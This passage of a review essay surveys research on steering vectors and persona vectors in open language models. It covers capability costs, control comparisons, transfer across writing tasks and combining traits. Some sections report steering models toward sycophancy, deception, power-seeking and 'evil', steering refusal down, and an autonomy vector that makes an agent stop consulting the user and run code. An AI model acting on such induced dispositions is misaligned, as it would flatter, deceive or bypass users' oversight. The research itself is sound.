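Published vectors usually come with a layer and a coefficient that worked well in some setting, and stronger steering can always produce a larger effect by damaging the model. Raj tested the same seven behaviours under stricter rules in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj split the questions for each behaviour into three sets, for computing the vector, choosing the settings and running the final test.

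Raj first chose the layer by its effect on behaviour alone, measured as the gain from the best positive coefficient plus the gain from the best negative one. Steering worked best at layers 11 to 16 in the three 32-layer models and at layers 17 to 19 in Qwen, which has 28 layers.

With the layer fixed, Raj chose a coefficient that would not cost too much on three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation). Let ΔA_k(α) be the change in accuracy on benchmark k, and let LCB be the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. A coefficient is allowed under a budget ε if

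min_k LCB[ΔA_k(α)] ≥ −ε.

Raj chose the allowed coefficient that changed behaviour most in the chosen direction. Zero is always allowed, so the procedure can leave the model unsteered. Raj calls the result a behaviour–capability frontier because it gives the largest available change in behaviour for each level of loss.

Raj then froze everything and tested the settings on new data. A setting passed if the lower end of the interval for its behavioural gain was above zero and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget. Each budget covers 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

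| Budget | Nonzero settings | Behavioural gain holds | Capability holds | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

On new questions, the average behavioural gain across the 109 distinct settings was nearly the same, and the settings kept almost the same ranking (Spearman correlation 0.945). Most failures came from the capability limits.

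The low survival rate with a one-point budget is partly due to measurement noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose a harmless vector changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is √(0.04/1500), about half a percentage point. The lower end of the confidence interval is therefore near −1 point on average, so the vector fails that benchmark about half the time. Raj's procedure also searches for the strongest effect within the budget, which favours settings that passed the first time by luck.

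Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control, using 20 vectors of each kind:

- random vectors of the same length as the real one;
- random vectors scaled to cause about the same KL divergence on prompts about other behaviours;
- vectors computed from the same questions after randomly swapping which answer counted as showing the behaviour.

All three kinds of comparison vector had almost no effect on average, but their individual effects can vary so widely that a real vector doesn't stand out. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length random vectors in 96% of settings, of the KL-matched ones in 84%, and of the shuffled ones in 72%. In Llama 3.1, the figure for shuffled vectors was only 53%. Shuffled vectors are probably a harder test because they are built from differences that the questions produce, which are more likely than a random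 direction to affect the answer.

### The frozen vectors in free text

Raj then had each model answer 24 open questions per behaviour, using the settings frozen under the three-point budget. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 4 without being told which ones were steered.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | Unsteered | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
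| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering increased and decreased sycophancy as intended, with a larger effect on questions about natural-language processing than on political ones. This is good evidence that, in models of this size, a vector from multiple-choice answers can change a persona trait in free text. But the test questions resemble the original ones, because in both the user states an opinion and asks the model to respond. The results therefore don't show whether the vector would make a model flatter someone who wants help with a recipe.

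Negative steering made the models refuse less, but positive steering did not make them refuse more. This may be because the method ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this limitation. The mean difference v is the average step from a complying activation to a refusing one. If the model was already about to refuse, its activation is near the refusing activation h⁺, and steering moves it to around h⁺ + v, which may be outside the range the model normally produces.

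In multiple-choice tests, Im and Li found that adding the mean difference made the target answer less likely on questions where the unsteered model already preferred it. This happened for all seven of their behaviours, with drops of 7 to 53 percentage points, including 34 for refusal. The averages over all questions still rose because steering made the target answer much more likely on the other questions. One remedy would be to set the activation's position along the steering direction v to a chosen level instead of always adding the same amount.

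Hallucination rose by about 0.2 whether the vector was added or subtracted. The simplest explanation is that any disturbance makes a model less accurate, so pushing away from hallucination also causes errors. Raj could have tested this with the control vectors, but used them only on multiple-choice questions. The hallucination vector transferred better to new questions than to a new answer format. When Raj applied it to two-option questions from TruthfulQA, it moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight combinations of model and sign.

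These results are less favourable than those of Panickssery and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues, who both found that positive steering increased hallucination in Llama 2. Raj averaged over three more models and used different steering strengths, and either difference could have affected the results.

Llama 3.1 left replies unfinished on 7 of the 24 refusal prompts under negative steering and 5 of the 24 hallucination prompts under positive steering. Raj excluded those prompts from all three conditions. This was necessary for a fair comparison, but it removed the cases that steering had disturbed most, which may also have affected the averages.

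### Sycophancy from one subject to another

Raj used multiple-choice questions to test sycophancy vectors across subjects, from natural-language processing to politics and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 conditions, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 9 of those 14.

The median retention of 46.5% would be a poor prediction for any particular model, because retention ranged from about −70% to about 270%. In Mistral, a vector that reduced sycophancy about natural-language processing slightly increased it about politics. In Llama 3.1, a political vector had a small effect on politics (0.032) and a larger one on natural-language processing (0.085).

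Nearly all the clear effects on the original subject came from reducing sycophancy. Positive steering never raised its multiple-choice score by more than 0.03, which fits the earlier finding that the sycophancy vector increases flattery mainly in free text.

### Questions that move the wrong way

Steering can also backfire on many questions even when the average score rises. If 55% of questions gain 2 points and 45% lose 1, the average still rises by 0.65 points. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each question in 40 multiple-choice sets, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B. They steered each question at seven strengths and fitted a straight line to the difference between the logits of the target answer and the other answer. A negative slope means that steering shifted the model away from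 the target answer.

In several question sets, nearly half of the questions had a negative slope. How well a vector worked depended more on the questions than on the model, since the question sets ranked similarly in both models (a correlation of 0.77).

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well without the instructions tended to work well with them (correlation 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), although the effects were usually smaller. Transfer was worse when the instructions had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model toward things it doesn't already do.

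The study used only multiple choice because earlier work had found that it generally agreed with free text. Given the later results, that agreement can't be assumed for refusal and hallucination. Results also differed between formats when *Sweep Less, Steer More* tried to tell which individual replies had changed by measuring how far each finished answer lay along the steering vector. In multiple choice, this measure separated successes from failures almost perfectly for three of five behaviours, but in free text it was unreliable.

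### Costs outside the protected benchmarks

Raj's cap on capability loss protected only the benchmarks it covered. With the cap set at three points, accuracy still fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written working.

This result is inconclusive for 42 of the 56 individual settings, where the confidence interval included zero. In the other 14, the interval was entirely on the side of a drop. Raj used 64 problems, so each problem counts for 1.6 points. If steering changed a fifth of the answers, the standard error would be about 5.6 points, and even a ten-point drop would be hard to detect. The average across settings is better evidence, but the 56 results aren't independent because every setting used the same 64 problems.

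Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by an average of 6.63% on Wikipedia articles. The damage closely followed the strength of the steering relative to the size of the activations, with a rank correlation of 0.819, compared with 0.572 for mathematics.

On the protected benchmarks, the model only chooses among ready-made answers, whereas a mathematics solution can run to hundreds of steered tokens, and each one can introduce an error. That may be why the damage didn't show up on the benchmarks. A cap meant for conversation should therefore include at least one task in which the model writes at length. Raj's cap also leaves out side effects on safety, which a later section covers.

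### The angle between two vectors predicts little

It would be useful to predict from the vectors alone whether steering one behaviour will disturb another. The obvious candidate is the cosine between them,

Γᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖).

Raj compared it with the measured effect Tᵢ→ⱼ, the change in the multiple-choice score for behaviour j after adding vector vᵢ. The comparison covered all 42 ordered pairs of behaviours at seven depths in four models, for a total of 1,176 measurements. Each added vector was 20% as long as a typical activation.

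The rank correlation between Γᵢⱼ and Tᵢ→ⱼ was 0.290, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). Vectors that point the same way tend slightly to move each other's behaviours the same way. With the signs removed, the correlation was 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the cosine did not predict the size of an unintended effect.

One reason is that the cosine is symmetric (Γᵢⱼ always equals Γⱼᵢ), but the effects need not be. A refusal vector could strongly affect sycophancy even if a sycophancy vector had no effect on refusal. The effects also varied with depth. Their average size was 0.036 at 42% of the way through the model and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths, even though the relative strength of the push was the same.

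Bhandari and colleagues found the same problem with the Big Five traits, where steering with one direction still changed another direction's trait even when the two were perpendicular. Researchers therefore can't rely on checking that two vectors are nearly perpendicular, and need to steer with one and measure the other behaviour.

### Answer format or behaviour?

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues described at the start, steering on social norms followed the old answer letters more than the meaning. Gao and colleagues had deliberately kept the same letter for each meaning when they computed their directions, so the letters couldn't cancel. The vectors of Panickssery and colleagues and of Raj may behave differently because they come from balanced questions, in which the term (p_A − p_B)ℓ should be close to zero.

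Balancing doesn't remove all effects of the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced both the letters and the "Yes" and "No" answers, yet steering still worked better when the target answer had a particular letter or wording. One corrigibility set was easier to steer toward B, and one self-awareness set toward A. In some sets, the letter and wording explained a large part of the variation in how well steering worked across questions.

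The simple formula assumes that the letter and the behaviour contribute separately to the activation. If they interact, averaging may not remove the format. The vector could also partly represent a feature of the options themselves, such as opening with an apology or a warning, since refusal options often start with a phrase like "I cannot". That would help a model choose between two listed answers but not write one.

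The first test keeps the vector fixed and changes the labels and order of the answer options. Gao and colleagues combined every assignment of letters to meanings with every order of the options and with three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), which made 108 versions of each item. The effect depended more on the symbol's place in its set (first, second or third) than on its position on the page. It was weaker with X/Y/Z and 1/2/3 in all four models, which suggests that part of it was tied to the original letters. In Qwen2.5 7B, the option's meaning had more influence than its symbol.

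A second test is to compute the vector before the model has seen the options. When Gao and colleagues took the activations from the end of the scenario, the effect on the probability of the old letters fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Most of the letter effect therefore came from activations recorded after the list of options.

Researchers can also remove the small component that carries most of the letter effect and test what is left. When Gao and colleagues did this in the social-norm experiments, the steering did not follow the meaning any better, so in that case the format effect was not masking an effective behaviour vector.

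Free text is the most important test for a persona trait, and it needs the same controls as multiple choice. Vectors computed from chat answers, which the next section covers, provide a useful comparison. If they steer a behaviour in free text and the multiple-choice vector does not, the behaviour is steerable and the multiple-choice vector is the problem. Raj's experiment would only need to steer the free replies with random and shuffled vectors too. That would show whether the rise in hallucination, which occurs whether the vector is added or subtracted, is specific to the hallucination vector.

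## Persona vectors taken from chat answers and applied to other writing tasks

Researchers compute persona vectors from ordinary chat answers that show a trait, so the multiple-choice format can't be the cause if these vectors lose strength in a new writing task. In July 2026, Melanie Subbiah, Zara Hall and Kathleen McKeown tested whether they do, using 36 writing styles, in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. Many vectors seemed weaker in emails and summaries than in short answers, and a few seemed stronger, but the two sets of scores are hard to compare.

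### How researchers build a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and later studies follow their method with small changes. A large model usually turns a description of the trait into pairs of opposed instructions and a set of questions, as in the Big Five experiments of Feng and colleagues. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) used five instructions for each side and 20 questions. One instruction for impoliteness was to be blunt and ignore courtesy.

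The model to be steered has to answer the questions itself, under both kinds of instruction, because the vector must come from its own activations. A judge model rates the answers, and the researchers discard those that don't follow the instruction. Wu and Henriksson kept an answer only if it scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the intended trait and coherence. Sometimes no usable answers remain. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not compute a vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because it refused to write any evil answers.

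Next, the researchers average the activation h over the T tokens of each answer:

h̄ = (1/T) Σ hₜ.

The persona vector is the mean difference between the two sets of averages. Researchers use the whole answer because a trait such as politeness is spread across many words. The vector also includes unintended differences between the two sets. If rude answers are shorter than polite ones, for example, the impoliteness vector will also contain brevity. The instruction is usually still in the prompt when researchers record the activations, so part of the vector may represent obeying an instruction to play a role.

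The last step is to choose a layer and a steering coefficient. Subbiah and colleagues tried whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20. They kept the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, then refined the coefficient in steps of 0.1. They tested each setting on only five questions. As in Raj's search, picking the highest score favours settings that did well partly by chance, so the trait score should fall somewhat on new prompts, even for the same task.

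### Which styles steer well

Subbiah and colleagues built their vectors for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first tested the vectors in the most favourable setting, on short questions like those used to build them, such as how to get better at public speaking. The table lists the styles that ranked near the top or bottom in both models.

| Among the ten best in both models | Among the ten worst in both models |
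|---|---|
| Bullet points | Tweet style |
| Step-by-step structure | Third-person perspective |
| Formal tone | Question-and-answer structure |
| Informal tone | Rhyme |
| Rhetorical questions | Conditional expressions |
| Words in capitals for emphasis | Screenplay |

When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often wrote sensible text without the style. Steering toward emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and steering toward onomatopoeia worked in Llama but not in Qwen, so steerability can't depend on the trait alone.

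Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a style steers well if it affects the whole text and resembles how models commonly write. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. The first condition fits their results poorly. Rhetorical questions and capitalised words are among the styles that steer best, though they appear only here and there in a text, while screenplays and third-person narratives are among the worst, though they affect every line. The second condition fits the results better, since chat models often write bullet points and seldom write screenplays. A proper test of the first condition would be to have people rate in advance how much of the text each style affects, then check whether the ratings predict the steering scores.

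A fixed vector may also be badly suited to some styles. It pushes every token in the same direction, whereas rhyme requires the end of one line to match the end of another. That would explain poor results on rhyme and perhaps on question-and-answer structure, but not on the third person.

### From short answers to emails and summaries

Subbiah and colleagues tested transfer on tasks from PLUME, a benchmark for adapting writing to a user's preferences. The models wrote 125 summaries of texts such as news articles and film reviews, and 100 emails based on texts such as reviews of research papers. The researchers used the same vectors, layers and coefficients they had chosen using short questions.

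Many styles scored very differently in the new tasks, and large losses were more common in summaries than in emails. Second-person narrative and structuring text with headers transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, one of the hardest to produce in short answers, scored much higher after transfer in both models.

The comparison has a serious weakness because each setting used a different judge and scale. GPT-4.1-mini rated the short answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, while GPT-4o rated the emails and summaries from −2 to 2 for how well they matched the user's preference. If a summary has no trace of tweet style, the first judge should give it 0 out of 100, but the second might reasonably give it a neutral 0, which is equivalent to 50 out of 100. A vector with no effect would then seem to have gained 50 points.

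The order of the traits changed considerably, which a difference in scale alone would not cause. But the two judges also followed different instructions, which could change the order. Scoring a sample of the short answers with GPT-4o would show how much of the change comes from the judge.

The published gap is also the difference between two steered scores, so it includes what the task produces without steering and doesn't measure how much of the vector's effect is retained. A short summary of a forum post already looks somewhat like a tweet. Answers to questions about public speaking often address the reader as "you", so the second person may have scored well there with little effect from the vector.

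### Does the new task leave room for the trait?

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that it may be unnatural for a model to add a personal style to summaries because summaries are impersonal. PLUME pairs each kind of source text with preferences chosen so that a writer could express them there, so the losses can't simply mean that the style was impossible.

Steering does change other properties of summaries. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers in thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They used a simpler method than the persona-vector one, computing mean differences at the last token of 100 pairs of contrasting texts. Topic, sentiment and reading difficulty all changed as intended. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the average sentiment of news summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from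 −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at a steering coefficient of 1 and 0.79 at a coefficient of 2. An instruction to emphasise optimistic viewpoints raised it to 0.27.

When the coefficient exceeded 2 in either direction, the models began to invent facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that the article didn't mention. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Steering sentiment led to more invention than steering reading difficulty, presumably because making bad news cheerful requires changing the facts, while simplifying a sentence doesn't. Larger models withstood stronger steering. Toxicity barely appeared until the text was already degrading, which Braun and colleagues attribute to safety training.

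Instructions hardly affected the quality of the summaries, and in larger models they controlled the text about as well as steering. Combining the two worked best. In Gemma 3 12B, steering with a matching instruction moved sentiment to about ±0.5 at a coefficient of ±0.5, while steering alone required a coefficient of about ±1.5. So a persona vector that seems too weak for a task may still be useful alongside a prompt.

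Braun and colleagues tested a range of coefficients on the summaries, while Subbiah and colleagues reused coefficients from short questions. Some of the styles that transferred badly may therefore have had the right direction but the wrong strength. Retuning the coefficients on a few summaries would show whether this was the problem.

Wu and Henriksson offer indirect evidence that the effect of steering depends on how much freedom a task allows. They steered three models with seven persona vectors while the models answered school exam questions, and had GPT-5.2 mark the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3 4B, steering changed the marks by an average of 0.26 on questions about literature and argument, but by only 0.07 on science questions. In Qwen3 32B, the figures were 0.105 and 0.010, but this difference is weak evidence because none of the seven vectors changed that model's marks significantly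 in either direction.

These marks measure the quality of the answers, not the trait. An answer about cell membranes could contain many jokes and still get full marks. Much of the change in Qwen3 4B also looks like general damage, since quality fell whether the researchers steered toward "hallucinating" or "factual". The results fit the idea that steering can affect open-ended tasks more, but they don't show that the persona appears more strongly in those tasks.

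Wu and Henriksson also tested transfer in the opposite direction, from chat answers to a narrow task, by having the steered models grade 4,500 answers. Steering toward "evil" or "impolite" made all three models grade more harshly, and steering toward "good" or "optimistic" made them grade more leniently. General damage to the models is unlikely to cause such opposite shifts. The shifts were no larger than 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale in the Qwen models, but reached 0.23 in gpt-oss-20b. Gilg and colleagues had suspected that the mixture-of-experts design of Qwen3.5 122B blocked steering, but gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture-of-experts model, so the design doesn't always make steering weak.

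The most direct test is still to compare steering with a plain instruction. Braun and colleagues did this for sentiment and reading difficulty, but the explanation remains untested for the 36 styles.

### Traits the model already shows

A trait may respond differently to steering if the model already has it. Zeng and colleagues examined this with 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They took the traits from four areas: how a therapist behaves, general style and personality, primary-school teaching, and work as an agent. They raised the coefficient in steps from 0 to 2.5 and had a judge rate how strongly the replies showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Let B be the average score without steering and Δ the average gain at 2.5, taken over all the layers they tried. They called a trait

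- natural if B ≥ 70 and Δ ≤ 10;
- steerable if B < 70 and Δ ≥ 10;
- intractable if B < 70 and Δ ≤ 10, or if the method produced no usable vector.

| Area | Traits | Qwen3 8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
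| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Hyperbole rose the most in both models, by 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. Hallucination, impoliteness and sycophancy also rose substantially in at least one model. Traits typical of a helpful assistant, such as being respectful or trustworthy, hardly changed. There is no vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, where it is one of the intractable traits.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from the model's default behaviour. This partly follows from the 100-point scale, because a trait that scores 90 without steering can gain at most 10 points and so automatically counts as natural. Subtracting the vector is a better test for such a trait. Feng and colleagues did this in Qwen2.5 7B for calmness, which scored 96.1 without steering. Adding the vector at a coefficient of 2 left the score at 95.5, but subtracting it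 at a coefficient of 1 cut the score to 54.8. The audit's method would have classed calmness as natural, even though steering can lower it substantially.

The same problem affects the audit's proposed shortcut, which predicts a trait's label from its unsteered score. Its predictions matched the full procedure's labels for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b, but high agreement was almost guaranteed because the labels are defined partly by the unsteered score.

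Traits outside the natural class, which the models did not already show, are more informative. Steering worked for 28 of these 29 traits in Qwen and 18 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b, so it can usually produce a trait that is absent from a model's normal replies. But Zeng and colleagues did not steer with random vectors, so it's unclear how much of each gain is specific to the trait. This uncertainty matters most for hallucination, which rose in Raj's experiment whether the vector was added or subtracted. The judge was also gpt-oss-20b, so that model rated its own replies.

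Subbiah and colleagues found that styles close to a model's normal writing steer best. The audit by Zeng and colleagues appears to contradict this because it ranked traits by how much the score rose under steering, whereas Subbiah and colleagues ranked them by their final score. If a model already uses bullet points in most answers, for example, bullet-point use would rank near the top by final score but near the bottom by increase. Reporting the unsteered score, the steered score and the difference for every trait would remove the confusion.

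### Dispositions and identities

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested whether steering depends on the kind of behaviour. They built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, applied them at layer 15, and compared the steered model's trait scores with those of the same model given a one-sentence description of the persona.

| Kind of behaviour | Steered | Prompted |
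|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A fifth group, formatting habits, gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing reliably, but for capital letters it often did worse than a prompt.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. But the model scored 89.1 when the prompt named the person, so it has that knowledge, and steering evidently didn't retrieve it. This differs from the trivia experiment described earlier, in which a small model often lacked the knowledge to answer. Bas and Novak did not test their explanation separately. A test could add a short biography to the prompt, without asking the model to imitate anyone,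 and check whether the vector then works.

Their ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. On average, steered replies scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted replies. The judge may have counted some of this text as hallucination, which was one of the behaviours that steering increased most. The paper's results for personality traits are also inconsistent. In its test of coefficients from 1 to 20, they peaked at lower scores than stock characters did. In that test, trait scores rose and then fell as the coefficient increased, while coherence and relevance fell throughout, so the ranking may depend on which coefficients are included in the average.

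The distance between the positive and negative examples for a behaviour did not predict how well its vector worked (r = −0.045 across the 50 behaviours), which agrees with the earlier evidence that geometry is a poor guide to steering. More examples did seem to help. For a vegan persona, a vector built from more examples could be applied at higher coefficients before the replies deteriorated.

### Combining several vectors

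Most real personas involve several traits at once. Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of applying two style vectors together, again on short questions. They could remove the overlap between the vectors and add them, apply each vector at its own best layer, or take the mean of the two after multiplying each by its own coefficient. Their remaining method scales all the vectors to length one, averages them and multiplies the result by a single coefficient α:

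h′ = h + (α/n) Σ vⱼ/‖vⱼ‖,

where n is the number of vectors. The table gives the average trait score of the two styles and the coherence score, both out of 100.

| Method | Qwen: trait | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then added | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Mean of tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
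| Equal-length mean, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Equal-length mean, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method lowered the trait scores by 16 to 40 points compared with steering for one style at a time. Only the equal-length mean kept the text coherent. The other three methods scored similarly, partly because they are identical whenever the two styles have different best layers.

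In the emails and summaries, trait scores fell further as the number of vectors rose to four, and most methods ended at zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2. For the equal-length mean, much of this loss follows from the formula, which weakens each vector as more are added. Subbiah and colleagues fixed α at twice the typical vector length m, so each of n styles gets a push of length 2m/n, which is m with two styles and m/2 with four. The weaker push would also explain why coherence improved as they added styles. They acknowledge that α probably needs to grow with n. Without that test, the results don't separate the loss caused by interference between the vectors from the loss caused by weaker steering.

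Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B with all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits, applying both vectors at the same layer with the full coefficient of 2.5 each. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and only one did in 67. In the other 40, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone. All 40 pairs combined two steerable traits, such as evil and sarcastic.

Zeng and colleagues interpret the natural traits as anchors that keep a combination from collapsing. A simpler explanation is that the model shows these traits without any help, so a second vector has to suppress the model's normal behaviour before the score can fall. The strength of the steering may matter as well. Two vectors of length m with cosine c add up to a push of length

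2.5m √(2 + 2c).

In the 40 pairs that failed, the average cosine was 0.24, which gives a combined push of about 3.9m. In the 67 pairs in which one trait survived, it was −0.02, which gives 3.5m. Both are well above the 2.5m used for single traits, and the group with the larger push did worse. But the 64 successful pairs had an average cosine of 0.13, between the other two, so the size of the push can't fully explain the results.

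Applying each vector at a different layer may reduce interference. Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model toward three or four undesirable traits at once and measured how fast each trait's score rose with the coefficient. For power-seeking in Llama, the slope was 0.026 when they averaged the vectors at one layer and 0.216 when they gave each vector its own layer. Here too, averaging divides each vector by three or four, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of interference from that of weaker steering.

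For each token and trait, Wicaksana and colleagues' own method picks the layer where recent activations have moved furthest toward that trait's vector, relative to the other traits. The method raised the power-seeking slope to 0.365 and had the highest slope in 21 of 28 comparisons, 15 of them statistically significant. It also adds the averaged vector at every layer while the model reads the prompt. Most of the improvement remained when they kept this step but fixed the layers, so the choice of layers may not be the main reason for it. Choosing layers for each token further increased trait strength significantly in only one of the four cases they checked. The slopes also don't measure coherence, which was the weak point of separate layers in Subbiah and colleagues' experiments.

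The most favourable evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who combined Big Five vectors in conversations. They wrote 100 dialogues with eight situations each, in which a character such as a food-truck owner has to stay recognisable while their mood changes. Before each reply, the model predicted how much of each trait the situation required, and the researchers added the corresponding mixture of vectors. A judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one in 73 to 91% of cases, depending on the model. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions hardly changed, but the model had predicted coefficients near zero for them, so those answers were barely steered.

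Choosing a new mixture for every reply means that no single setting has to suit the whole conversation. But the steered model also had an extra step for predicting how the character should feel, which the unsteered model lacked. Adding the predicted traits to the unsteered model's prompt as words would show how much the vectors themselves contribute.

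## Agent dispositions and strategic games: five probed traits and one shared effect

The audit by Zeng and colleagues used a judge to score nine agent traits, including autonomy, from written answers to questions such as how the model would proceed, so the scores reflect how the model describes its work. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, instead counted an agent's tool calls, such as web searches. Yap built vectors for five traits. The best of them sharply changed which tools the agent called, but all five had much the same main effect.

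### From features to a steering vector

Yap used Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Yap did not fit probes to the activations directly, but first translated them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation x it computes

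z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b))), x̂ = W_decᵀz + b,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and TopK keeps only the k largest entries. In this model x has 2,048 entries. In the autoencoders behind the five vectors, z has 16,384 entries, but at most 96 of them are nonzero for any token. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching row of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the activation. Single features often correspond to something a person can recognise, which single entries of x rarely do.

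Yap generated 1,520 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair meant to bring out a trait and the other meant to suppress it. For each trait, a ridge probe w then learned to tell the two kinds apart from the features at the last token. The steering vector is

v = W_decᵀw = Σ wⱼdⱼ,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j. Adding v therefore pushes the activation along each feature's direction in proportion to the feature's weight in the probe. Changing the features themselves would be less precise, because TopK discards every feature outside the k largest, and a small increase might have no effect.

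Decoding maps the probe's weights into activation space, but probe weights often steer worse than a mean difference. If Yap had instead decoded the difference between the mean features of the two sets of prompts, z̄⁺ − z̄⁻, the result would have been close to the ordinary mean difference of the activations. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes a vector built from such differences in only a few features, which respond selectively to the behaviour. Yap did not compare the probe vectors with a mean difference, so some of the weaker results may be due to how the vectors were built.

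### What the steered agent did

Yap gave the agent 50 tasks in coding, research, communication and data analysis. The agent could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question, and it had up to five turns. Yap tested one unsteered condition and 35 steered ones, for 1,800 runs in total.

The unsteered agent made only 67 tool calls in 50 runs, and 52 of them were questions to the user. In 38% of the runs it called no tools. The table shows the effect of the autonomy vector, with averages per run.

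| Steering with the autonomy vector | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Runs without any call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| α = 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| α = 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| α = 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| α = 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| α = 2, only while reading the prompt | 0.24 | 1.16 | 42% |
| α = 2, only while writing | 0.74 | 0.32 | 38% |

At α = 2, the agent made seven times as many non-question tool calls as the unsteered agent. Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, was about 1.0 (95% interval 0.60 to 1.43). Nearly half of the steered agent's calls ran code, which the unsteered agent never did. At α = 5, the agent stopped calling tools.

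At α = 1, the first step of the increase, the agent made more calls of both kinds, asking and acting, although the rise in questions could be chance (p = 0.21). This doesn't quite fit a change from asking to acting. Mild steering may simply make the agent more active.

Steering only while the model wrote had no detectable effect. Yap concludes that the model settles whether to ask or act while reading the prompt, and that its recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text, carry this decision forward. But the recurrent layers may not be needed to explain the lack of effect. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 8B, an ordinary transformer, and traced the choice between calling a tool and answering directly to the activation at the last token of the prompt. That activation determines the first token of the reply, which in Qwen3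 is a special token if the model calls a tool. Steering that starts after the prompt therefore misses the decision. Steering during the prompt can't account for the full effect in Yap's experiment, though, because steering throughout produced 2.10 other calls per run and steering only the prompt produced 1.16.

This null result is about choosing an action, so it isn't a reason to avoid steering a model's tone while it writes. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) lists adding the vector to each new token as a current best practice, and Panickssery and colleagues changed sycophancy in free text by steering only the tokens after the user's prompt.

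### One agency axis, or one crude measure

Yap scored every vector on five measures, all computed from the record of each run. A run counts as autonomous if it contains no question to the user and as deferential if it contains at least one, so these two are the same measure with the sign reversed. The table omits one of them and gives Cohen's d for the remaining four measures at α = 2.

| Vector | No question to the user (autonomy) | Other tool calls (tool use) | Number of turns (persistence) | Share of calls that run code or write files (risk) |
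|---|---|---|---|---|
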